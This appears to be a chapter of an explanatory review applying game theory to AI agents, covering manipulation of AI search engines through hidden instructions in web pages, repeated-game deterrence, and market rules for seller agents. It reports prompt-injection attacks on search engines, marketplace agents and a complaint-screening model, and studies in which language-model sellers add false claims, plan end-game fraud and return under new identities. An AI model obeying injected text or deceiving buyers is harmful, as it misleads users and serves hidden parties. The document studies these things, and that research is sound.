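Running the simulator more times can shrink the gap between the estimated payoffs and the simulator's true averages, though halving the error generally takes about four times as many runs. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves that with enough runs, every equilibrium of the simulated game is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium of the estimated table, and that approximate equilibria of the table are also approximate equilibria of the simulated game. With too few runs, the table can contain false equilibria. Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria in 100 random auction games with 100 runs per combination of strategies, and the number fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000.

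Even a perfectly accurate table omits most possible policies. Wellman and colleagues say that theory offers little help with this problem, except in the limit where the pool includes every policy, so analysts rely on experiments. As in self-play, they usually check a solution by training new opponents against it, but poorly trained opponents can miss its weaknesses. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) improves this training step for networks of up to 10,000 devices. Players using its method, MetaDOAR, earned higher average payoffs per device than those using competing methods at every network size tested. But higher payoffs don't show that a solution is harder to exploit, since both players can do well while each overlooks a profitable deviation.

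Finally, the simulator may misrepresent the network. CyGym lets each player take one action per time step and gives each exploit a fixed chance of success against a vulnerable device. The attacker can use secret exploits that the defender has never seen, but these are drawn from a distribution that both players know, so kinds of attack outside it can't occur. The agentic game labels each agent benign or malicious, but a real agent might follow only part of an injected instruction, or follow it only on certain tasks. If the simulator gives an injection a 5% chance of working and the true figure is 30%, more runs will reduce the sampling error in the estimated payoffs but won't correct this mistake. Correcting it requires injecting instructions into real agents and counting how often they comply.

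## Rival sellers manipulating an AI search engine, round after round

An AI search engine retrieves web pages and passes them to a language model, which writes a single answer, so anyone who owns one of those pages can insert instructions for the model. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested this on Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The researchers filled 50 pages of their own with invented cameras, books and news, hid instructions on some of them, and asked both search engines for recommendations. On Bing, the hidden text made a camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a comparable rival. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, hidden text raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

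The researchers then had four listings compete and varied how many used hidden text. A seller gained by attacking no matter how many others already did, but all the sellers got fewer recommendations when everyone attacked than when nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Nash's 1951 example in which the players end up with −1 each. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers reached through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several listings used hidden text. These results describe the systems of early 2024. The test questions also named the researchers' own website, which ensured that the engines read the planted pages.

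### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Manipulation still works on newer models. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) moved a chosen business to first place in 62 of 124 trials on two commercial Claude models.

Honest rewriting has much less effect. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods, such as adding statistics or putting a summary at the top, on six kinds of content. With GPT-4o-mini as the search engine's model, only three of the 54 combinations of method and content produced a statistically significant rise in citation order. For retail products, the best method raised a page by 0.36 places on average, while putting a page first in the material the model reads raised it by 2.77. The gains from rewriting also shrank toward zero as more sellers adopted the same method.

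Puerto and colleagues conclude that the sellers are playing a zero-sum game, but this follows largely from their choice to measure the order in which pages are cited. When one page moves up, another moves down, so if every page is rewritten, the average change has to be close to zero, whatever happens to the quality of the answers. Nestaas and colleagues counted how often a product was recommended at all, which can fall for every seller.

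Rewriting looks more useful when the measure is how much of an answer draws on a page, rather than how early the answer cites it. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a measure in *Beyond the Vacuum*, with five competing pages per question. When no rival had rewritten its page, an untouched page scored 20.03, close to an equal one-fifth share, and the best single rewriting technique raised this to 23.44. A model trained to read all five pages and choose a combination of techniques raised it to 32.62. This method's results also declined more slowly than those of the alternatives as more rivals rewrote their pages.

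The best evidence from the real web comes from *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which traced a Chinese network that sells influence over AI answers. The network publishes promotional articles for paying clients on platforms that AI assistants read, often as ranked lists with the client at the top. *GEOHunter* linked 1,985 accounts to the network and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. Nine assistants were tested with buyers' questions, and the network's known accounts had written 4.5% of the pages they cited. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. The articles may not be why the clients appeared, since clients with more articles were no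 more likely to appear.

A national television broadcast exposed the trade in March 2026. The number of accounts publishing paid articles each month did not fall afterwards, but on the platform the researchers studied most closely, the share of paid articles whose titles promised a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026.

### Holding back under the threat of retaliation

These campaigns are long enough for rivals to respond to each other. Among the smaller brands with at least 50 articles, each brand's longest campaign lasted a median of 196 days. In a repeated game, an attack can bring retaliation in a later round, which can change a seller's best choice.

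Suppose two sellers each choose in every round whether to attack or hold back. The table gives the payoff to the seller choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Attack | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, attacking pays more whatever the rival does, so both attack and each gets P. Now suppose that each seller holds back until the other attacks, and from then on attacks forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Each seller multiplies the next round's payoff by the discount factor δ, the following round's by δ², and so on. Holding back forever is then worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Attacking now earns T once and P in every later round. Holding back is at least as good when

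R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, holding back yields 7.5 and attacking yields 6.5. At δ = 0.4, holding back yields 5 and attacking yields about 5.7. S doesn't appear in the formula because a seller who attacks first never holds back against an attacker.

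Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out these payoffs for two sellers of interchangeable goods who share a market worth 1 per round. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. A seller who alone succeeds takes the whole market, and if neither succeeds they split it equally. If both succeed, the engine's answers get worse and users trust them less, so the sellers split a market worth only β, a number below 1. The average payoffs are

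R = 1/2

T = 1/2 + p/2 − c

P = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c

and the condition for holding back becomes

δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

A higher attack cost c lowers the threshold, so a search platform could lower it by penalizing every attack. A lower β also lowers it, because mutual attack then does more damage and retaliation is a stronger threat. But costs may be very low in practice. Hu cites experiments on ranking attacks that cost about $15 to $450 to run, little compared with the sales of a popular product. If c is close to zero, the threshold is 1/(1 + (1 − β)p), which never falls below 0.5, even if mutual attack destroys the market.

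### When weaker attacks lead to more of them

In Hu's model, whether a defence that makes attacks less successful also makes them rarer depends on what happens to the cost of attacking. The table gives the lowest δ at which sellers can refrain from attacking, with β = 0.4.

| Attack success (p) | Cost fixed at 0.1 | Cost equal to 0.1p |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.62 |
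| 30% | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.75 |

With a fixed cost, the threshold rises very slightly at first and then falls. At 10% success, an attack costs more than it gains, so no seller has a reason to attack. If weaker attacks also cost less, as in the last column, every reduction in success makes it harder for sellers to hold back. The threat of retaliation then weakens faster than the temptation to attack, because the gain from a first attack shrinks in proportion to p, while the damage from mutual attack depends on both attacks succeeding and shrinks with p².

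For sellers with δ = 0.6, cutting the success rate from 80% to 50% in the last column ends their restraint. Both then attack in every round, and at least one attack succeeds 75% of the time. But the last column also lowers the cost of writing an attack, which a defence wouldn't normally do. If the cost stayed at 0.08, its level at 80% success, the threshold for δ would fall from 0.54 to 0.52 and the sellers could still hold back.

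Hu also considers sellers who can choose the strength of their attacks. With δ = 0.6 and a cost of 0.1p, the most profitable attack succeeds only 28% of the time, so a defence that capped success at 50% would change nothing. Hu calls such cases "futile defense regions". This result assumes that the victim retaliates with an attack of the same strength. If both sellers switched to 80% attacks after the first one, attacking first would be worth 0.95 and holding back 1.25. Capping success at 50% would then be harmful, because it would weaken the retaliation that deters both sellers from attacking.

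Unequal sellers find it harder to hold back. Suppose one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 50%, and each pays 0.08 per attack. The stronger seller then needs a δ of at least 0.86, up from 0.54 against an equal rival, because it earns 0.45 per round when both attack, only slightly less than the 0.5 it earns when both hold back.

Sellers also need more patience to sustain restraint when the punishment is milder. Under tit-for-tat, a seller answers each attack with one attack and then holds back again. Hu's threshold for this strategy is 1 − 2c/p. With a cost of 0.1p, the threshold is 0.8 at every success rate, so weakening the attacks has no effect on restraint.

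### The folk theorem

When δ meets the threshold, restraint is an equilibrium, but not the only one. If each seller expects the other to attack in every round, attacking is a best response at any δ. Hu writes that patient players "prefer long-term cooperation", but this is true only if each expects the other to retaliate against attacks and otherwise hold back.

The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, trace it back at least to James Friedman's work in 1971. In the version they prove, the players agree on some pattern of play that gives each of them at least as much as an equilibrium of the single round. They can sustain it if, for every player,

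δ ≥ (ū − v)/(ū − u)

where ū is the player's highest possible payoff, v is the payoff from the agreed pattern, and u is the payoff from the single-round equilibrium that serves as punishment. The condition for grim trigger is the case where ū = T, v = R and u = P.

The theorem allows very lopsided outcomes. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one seller could attack in every second round while the other never attacks, giving the attacker an average of 4 and the victim 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual attack, which gives each seller 1 per round, both do best to keep to it as long as δ is at least 0.85. Taking turns to attack, holding back forever and attacking forever are also equilibria. A regulator who knew every payoff and discount factor in this market therefore couldn't predict how much manipulation to expect without also knowing what the sellers expect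 of each other. Those expectations might come from past behaviour, industry custom or direct communication.

### A known last round

If both sellers know which round is last, they both attack in it because nobody can retaliate afterward. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they attack then too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Mutual attack in every round is the only equilibrium, even if there are 1,000 rounds.

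This argument assumes that players pursue every gain, however small. Suppose two sellers plan to hold back for 100 rounds unless someone attacks. A seller's best departure from this plan is to attack in round 100, which gains 2 in total, or 0.02 per round. Sellers who ignore gains that small can hold back throughout, in what is called an approximate equilibrium. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) uses such equilibria in a pricing game with a fixed number of rounds, where they can support any price from the lowest to the highest.

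The threat still works if sellers don't know which round will be the last. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each round, it will last 100 rounds on average, and δ is 0.99 for sellers who have no other reason to discount the future.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Hu assumes that each seller learns after each round whether the other attacked. Real sellers see rankings, citations and visitor numbers, which also change for reasons other than attacks. The network that Tang and colleagues studied makes attackers even harder to identify, because its accounts pose as news outlets or experts and their articles read like ordinary ones. In experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, hidden text on one page could also promote a different page. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention the page that carried the text.

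Grim trigger works badly under these conditions. If an innocent drop in ranking has a 5% chance of looking like an attack in each round, permanent retaliation begins after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody attacks. Capitaine and colleagues propose that the players agree on how often each should take each action, collect evidence of what the others do, and switch to permanent punishment only when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is complying.

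Let γ be the chance that the test ever punishes innocent players, and τ the average number of rounds it needs to catch a significant violation. The condition on patience becomes

δ^τ ≥ (ū − (1 − γ)v)/(ū − u)

With the payoffs used above and γ = 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.54. So δ must be at least 0.54 if the test catches a violation in one round, 0.94 if it takes 10 rounds, and about 0.99 if it takes 50. Sellers who expect to meet for 100 rounds can therefore sustain restraint even if detection takes about 60 rounds. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, because sellers can still get away with violations too small to detect.

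A test that runs continuously throughout the game can keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit. But Capitaine and colleagues prove that it deters only players who cheat in the same way throughout, so someone who cheats now and then might escape. Testing separate batches of rounds deters any pattern of cheating, but it doesn't limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole game. If every batch has the same chance of a false alarm, one will eventually happen.

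Both tests need a record of what each player did, and search sellers often don't have one. Greater patience can't make up for a test that can't tell an attack from an ordinary change in ranking.

### A few AI providers advising many clients

Sellers may also leave these decisions to AI agents, many of which may run on models from the same few companies. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) treat those companies as the players. Each company tells its clients what to do, the clients obey, and the company tries to maximise their total payoff. Clients meet at random and don't know which company advises their opponent.

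In one example, the clients play a prisoner's dilemma. Two clients who cooperate get −2 each, and two who defect get −4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients and the other advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect.

- A client of the large provider meets a cooperator 90% of the time and a defector 10% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3.
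- A client of the small provider exploits a cooperator 90% of the time and meets another defector 10% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

The large provider's clients mostly play against each other, so if it told them all to defect, they would average −4. Cooperation therefore emerges in a single round, without any threat of retaliation, but the large provider, which is responsible for most of it, does worse than the small one. Its clients would gain by switching to the small provider, but Shaki and colleagues rule this out by fixing each provider's share. In another of their games, where players win by choosing what the majority chooses, the larger provider does better.

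The assumption about what providers want matters here. A marketing firm that charged sellers for each promotional article would earn more if the sellers all attacked one another, so advising both sides would give it no reason to recommend restraint.

Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for providers in the repeated game. Punishing a provider that breaks an agreement is difficult because providers see how many clients took each action but not who advised them. Suppose three providers with 50%, 30% and 20% of clients have agreed to recommend restraint, and 15% of clients attack. Any of the three could be responsible, so the other two cannot tell whom to punish.

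The proof solves this by having the providers review one provider at a time. As a test, the provider under review occasionally tells all its clients to take the same unexpected action, at moments the others can't predict. Suppose the largest provider is cheating and the smallest is under review. Eventually a test coincides with the cheating, and 35% of clients attack. The smallest provider could have caused at most 20% to attack, so the others clear it and review the next one. When the largest provider is under review, the others are complying, so it could have caused every unexpected action alone, and they never clear it. Unexpected actions also occur more often than its tests should produce, so the others punish it.

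This procedure works only if providers know each other's shares, follow a shared schedule and care a great deal about the future. Shaki and colleagues describe their work as theoretical and forward-looking and don't suggest that any current provider behaves this way.

### When restraint harms buyers

Restraint among search manipulators benefits the search engine's users, but the same restraint among sellers who set prices is collusion, because each avoids undercutting the others and buyers pay more. Collina and colleagues note that pricing algorithms in earlier simulations learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts, and ask what happens when one seller goes back to setting prices by hand.

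In the paper's model, N sellers with no costs each choose a price between 0 and 1 in every round. The cheapest seller makes the sale, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share it. The AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game. A human seller follows a no-regret strategy, meaning the seller earns almost as much over many rounds as the best fixed price would have earned. This is an assumption about people, and the paper reports no experiment with them.

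Suppose ten AI agents all charge 1, so each earns 0.1 per round, and a human takes over from one of them. The agents were in equilibrium, so the change can't raise that seller's profit noticeably above 0.1. But the human also does almost as well as any fixed price would have done. A fixed price of 0.5 must therefore have earned no more than about 0.1, which means that the other sellers' lowest price was above 0.5 in at most 20% of rounds. Applying the same reasoning to every possible price limits the average market price to

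(ln N + 1)/N

which is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. Collina and colleagues give this bound for any seller whose profit was no higher than the median. If M sellers switch to no-regret strategies, whoever they are, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1). That is 0.41 for three human sellers and 0.09 for five.

The agents' threats determine how far the price falls. If they respond to any undercutting by charging 0 forever, one human's first price cut brings the market price down to 0. If they threaten to charge 1/N instead, the threat still deters the other agents from undercutting, and the price settles near 0.1 in a market of ten sellers.

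Laboratory experiments that Collina and colleagues cite partly support this. In two of them, prices rose as AI agents replaced more of the human sellers. In a third, prices were lower in markets that mixed people and AI agents than in markets with only people, because the people and agents had trouble coordinating.

The protection is weak in small markets. With two sellers, the bound is 0.85, and high prices can persist against a human who follows a no-regret strategy. If the agents know which sellers have switched to manual pricing and can change their strategies in response, the protection disappears, and the price can stay high with any number of sellers.

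## Rules for a market where sellers' agents can lie

Sellers who meet repeatedly can sometimes restrain each other by threatening to retaliate, but most online sellers also trade through a platform that can set rules for all of them. Mechanism design is the part of game theory concerned with choosing such rules. The designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for a game in which self-interested players will produce it. This is difficult because the players know things the designer doesn't. In the markets described here, AI agents write the sellers' listings. A seller knows whether its jacket is waterproof, but the platform can't check.

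A rule is incentive compatible if honesty is each player's best response when the others are honest. Some rules are also strategy-proof, a stronger condition under which honesty does at least as well as any lie, no matter what the others do. A workable rule must also satisfy voluntary participation, meaning no honest player would do better by staying out of the market.

### Setting a penalty without seeing quality

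Suppose that lying about a product earns the seller an extra 3 per sale. Buyers complain after 60% of dishonest sales and 5% of honest ones, since some honest parcels arrive late or disappoint. The platform sees only the complaints and charges the seller F for each one. On average, a lie changes the seller's profit by 3 − 0.6F, while an honest sale changes it by −0.05F. Honesty is at least as good when

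−0.05F ≥ 3 − 0.6F

which means that F must be at least 3/0.55, or about 5.45.

At that penalty, an honest seller loses about 0.27 per sale to mistaken complaints. A seller that makes 0.20 on each honest sale would leave, so the rule fails voluntary participation for that seller. The platform could compensate every seller 0.27 per sale without changing the payoff difference between lying and honesty. But a seller could then buy its own products, never complain, and collect 0.27 each time.

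The penalty depends on the gap between the two complaint rates. If buyers notice fewer lies, the gap narrows and honest sellers pay more.

| Complaints after lies | Penalty needed | Cost to an honest seller per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.45 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 12 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 60 | 3.00 |

In the inspection game, a higher fine didn't reduce offences because the inspectors responded by checking less. A higher penalty works here because the complaint rates are fixed. If buyers grew careless as lies became rarer, the 60% complaint rate would fall and the penalty would no longer be enough.

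### New identities and empty accounts

A platform can't take more than a seller has to lose. If the account holds only 4, a lie is worth at least 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6, so the seller lies. If opening a new account costs 1, the seller can abandon the old one at the first complaint, so a lie is worth 2.4. A deposit of 5.45 would deter a single lie, but a seller that makes ten dishonest sales before the first complaint gains 30 and loses only the deposit.

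A rule is false-name-proof if no player can gain by posing as several. Strategy-proof rules can fail this test. Suppose an auction sells two licences and charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. Honest bidding is then the best strategy for anyone who uses one name. If a rival bids 10 for the pair, a bidder who values the pair at 8 would lose by bidding honestly. But if that bidder enters under two names, each offering 9 for one licence, both names win. The first name pays 1, because the other bidders would receive 10 in value without it and receive 9 with it. The second pays 1 for the same reason, so the bidder pays 2 in total for licences it values at 8. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists research on false names in auctions, voting and matching, including work by Makoto Yokoo and colleagues from 2001.

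AI agents make it easy to operate under false identities. According to *AgentValve* (2026), blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 AI-agent identities by October 2026. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 steps, with three runs per setting. One dishonest operator controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever one of its identities fell below a reputation of 0.3, the operator replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8.

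The operator took 10% to 17% of the revenue when it controlled nine of the twelve identities, depending on which model the buyers used. The buyers avoided most of the fraud but also bought less, with bids falling from about 10 per step to 6 as the number of dishonest identities rose from three to nine. Karten and colleagues programmed the identity switching, so the experiment tests how buyers cope with it, not whether a selling agent would devise it. Starting every newcomer at a low reputation would make switching less attractive but would also punish honest newcomers.

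Another approach is to make false identities useless instead of detecting them. *AgentValve* authorises payments only up to the capacity of the links between participants. An attacker can create thousands of identities and link them to each other, but its victims' total exposure depends on the links between honest participants and the attacker's group. *Anduin* (2026) calculates ratings from agents' past payments, using 157 days of records from a large agent marketplace. An attacker can inflate a simple sales count by sending money around its own accounts, but *Anduin* proves a minimum amount that an attacker must spend to manipulate its ratings. Neither method stops a well-connected seller from lying.

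### Penalising only excess complaints

Honest sellers lose 0.27 per sale in the example because the platform charges for every complaint. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a rule called CARP that forgives a normal rate of complaints. The platform observes each seller's complaint rate D and lowers its reputation r, a score between 0 and 1, by

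c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where τ is the complaint rate the platform forgives and c sets the overall severity. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. Buyers check trusted sellers' claims less carefully, so each lie by a trusted seller draws fewer complaints. In the main tests, τ is 7.5%, one and a half times the rate of mistaken complaints, and λ is about 3.6. Reputation recovers gradually, and a seller with a low reputation makes fewer sales.

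Forgiveness leaves some room to cheat. With the complaint rates from the example, a seller could lie in about 4.5% of its sales and keep its complaint rate at 7.5%. Small sellers may also suffer from bad luck. An honest seller with 20 sales has a 26% chance of receiving at least two complaints, a rate of 10% or more.

Yang and colleagues tested the CARP rule in 30 markets of 30 sellers each, drawn from real catalogues of 793,678 products. Four language models wrote the listings over five or six rounds. Telling the models to be honest did little. Under pressure to beat rivals, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three standard reputation rules.

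Lost sales alone barely changed how these sellers behaved, though a rational seller would have lied less. Even when the researchers explained in the prompt that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, about half of the claims the sellers added were false. The sellers changed their behaviour when the researchers added a note after each fall in reputation, blaming the seller's latest change and telling it to reverse that change. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones.

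Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because sellers that faced no penalty never received the note and kept lying. But the note includes the cause of the loss and an instruction for fixing it, so it supplies much of the reasoning that a rational seller would do for itself. The neutral comparison note included neither, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of the instruction. A platform also doesn't normally control the prompt of a seller's agent, and a seller that wanted to lie could leave the note out. CARP would still partly protect buyers by reducing that seller's sales.

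### Staking money on a claim

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, over ten rounds, with five runs of each condition. Sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and the platform fixed the prices.

| Delivered | Advertised | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
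| High quality | High quality | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality | High quality | 6 | −4 |

The buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. Lying was therefore the most profitable choice in every round. A seller could spend its budget of 18 on nine low-quality items and earn 54 by passing them off as high quality, or make four genuine high-quality items and earn 16. The only equilibrium is for every seller to lie from the start, but only an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales per run, or about 13%, were counterfeit.

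The sellers' stated plans were less honest than their actions. When Lei and colleagues questioned them before they acted, all of them planned to exploit the final rounds, when a reputation is no longer worth protecting. About 63% planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 43% planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. Many of these planned frauds evidently didn't happen.

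In a second version of the market, sellers could stake 8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and would receive the stake if the claim was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who stakes money on a lie earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the honest profit of 4 when p is above 1/4. Challenging is worthwhile for any buyer who thinks the chance of a lie is above 1/8. Counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, while sellers' profits and buyers' gains both rose.

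Theory explains only part of this improvement. Staking was optional, and a rational liar facing buyers who purchase everything would not stake and would keep its 6. Lei and colleagues show that stakes separate honest sellers from dishonest ones at an equilibrium where buyers refuse unstaked claims of high quality, but their GPT-4o buyers didn't refuse them. Stakes also had little effect when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8 without stakes. The scheme also requires someone who can verify quality after the sale.

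### Eight markets with hostile traders

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight sets of rules in a barter market. Each of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other side's goods without delivering its own. After 50 rounds of ordinary trading in each market, the researchers added hostile agents that always cheated. There were 4 of them from round 51, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151 to round 200. The table shows the average utility of the ordinary agents.

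| Rules | How they work | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade if both sides agree to use it | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop bad partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | An automated regulator warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | Agents warn each other | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
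| Contracts | Two agents sign a deal with a penalty for breaking it | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to bring a case | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Four of the seven formal systems did worse than communication alone. Contracts reduced the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717, because agents rejected many proposals or let them expire. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that reached execution. Filing fees discouraged complaints, and agents left it to others to pay for sanctions. An honest trader loses nothing under mediation, because it gives up only the chance to cheat. Mediation was already ahead before any hostile agents arrived, so its lead doesn't come only from resisting attacks.

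Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with hostile agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, and improved the agents' instructions over six versions. The strongest version quoted real past trades and added insinuations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also flooded traders with attractive offers that it didn't intend to honour. Ordinary agents' utility fell by 13.3%, from 1556 in the market with scripted cheats to 1350, and stayed positive throughout.

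Each figure comes from a single run. One of the six attacks raised utility by 14%, to 1773. Ng and Shen attribute this increase to the extra trading the attackers provided, but chance could also produce a difference of that size. If so, the 13.3% loss and some of the gaps in the table may not be reliable.

Contracts did much better in a larger study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), which tested six models in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma and ran each combination three times. On a scale where 0% is the payoff if all players defect and 100% is the payoff if all cooperate, the average was 7% without any mechanism, 23% with a detailed reputation record, 70% with mediation and 80% with contracts. In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation at an equilibrium, so the differences come from how the models used them. *CoopEval* also notes that universal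 defection remains an equilibrium under all of them.

The two studies' findings on contracts may differ because Ng and Shen's traders had to negotiate a contract for each deal, while players in *CoopEval* voted on one proposed contract before a single game. The traders could also remember and avoid cheats without a formal system, so contracts helped them less.

Mediation doesn't solve the problem of hidden quality. In Ng and Shen's market, a trader can fail to deliver but can't deliver a bad product. A neutral program can confirm that a seller delivered a jacket, but not that the jacket is waterproof.

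### Honest rankings in matching markets

Matching markets assign people to places without using prices, as when students rank schools. Participants are honest if they submit their true rankings. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested five sets of rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in markets with five applicants and five places. They ran 100 trials for every combination of rules, model, scenario and set of preferences.

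Under deferred acceptance, a school holds its best applicants provisionally and can replace them if better ones apply later. A student rejected by a favourite school can still compete for the next one on equal terms, so ranking schools honestly never hurts the student. Under the Boston rules, acceptance is final at each step. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find the second choice already full, so the student can sometimes do better by ranking the second choice first.

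The agents mostly behaved as the theory predicts. With two sets of preferences taken from an earlier experiment on people, 95% of agents reported their true rankings under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% of the people. When applicants chose in random order, which is also strategy-proof, 99% to 100% were truthful. Under the Boston rules, many agents misreported their preferences, and those who did often got a better place. The exception was top trading cycles, a more complicated strategy-proof system in which applicants in effect trade their priorities at different schools. Under that system, Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time.

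Hoshino and colleagues noticed that agents' reasoning sometimes named deferred acceptance and its best strategy, although the prompt had mentioned neither. Textbooks in the models' training data presumably covered both. A platform that invents its own penalty rule can't count on the training data covering that rule.

### Agents that misread the rules or obey someone else

Under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is an agent's best choice, but the agent may not recognise this. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two models faced the same strategy-proof rule. One bid its true value in all 30 trials and the other did so in only one, although the outcome was efficient every time.

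Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that changing how an auction is presented can reduce such mistakes. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, four older models underbid by an average of 0.5 to 5.3 on items worth up to 49. When the price instead rose step by step and the models only had to decide whether to stay in, the average error shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2. The rising-price version is obviously strategy-proof, meaning that whenever a bidder could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing. More capable models already bid close to honestly, so simpler rules help them less.

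An honest player under a strategy-proof rule doesn't need to worry about other players' mistakes, because honesty is best whatever they do. Buyers in the penalty example lack this protection. If the platform sets the penalty at 6, an honest sale costs the seller 0.3 on average and a lie costs 0.6, but a seller that doesn't notice the difference keeps lying, which loses it money and still harms buyers. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they told language models to lie just enough to stay within the complaint rate that CARP forgives. A perfectly calculating liar would have misled about 2% of buyers, but the models misled 24% to 35%, even as their reputations collapsed. The harm can therefore exceed what the calculation for a rational liar predicts.

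Prompt injection causes a different failure, since the person who controls the agent's choice may not be the one penalized for it. Suppose a rival hides an instruction in a supplier's document, and a seller's agent then adds a false claim to its listing. The seller pays the penalty and the rival gains customers. A higher penalty gives the seller a reason to secure its agent, but it doesn't deter the rival and, if anything, makes the attack more damaging to the seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market of restaurants and customers, with attacks that include prompt injection, fake credentials and psychological persuasion.

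A dishonest seller can also target the platform's own software. Suppose a language model screens complaints, and text in the seller's listing causes it to dismiss two-thirds of the complaints about that seller's lies. The complaint rate after lies falls from 60% to 20%, and the penalty needed to deter lying rises from 5.45 to 20. At the old penalty, each lie earns 1.91.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, works out how much influence of this kind a payment rule can tolerate. The setting is paid advice, where the adviser's report should affect the decision but not the later verdict on whether the advice was good. Faithful advice remains the best choice if

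γ > b + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more an adviser earns by being honest than by telling the best lie when they can't influence the verdict, and b is what the adviser could gain from swaying the decision itself. L is the most the payment can change with the verdict, and ε is how far the report can shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts. With γ = 2, b = 0.5 and L = 10, the rule works if ε is below 7.5%.

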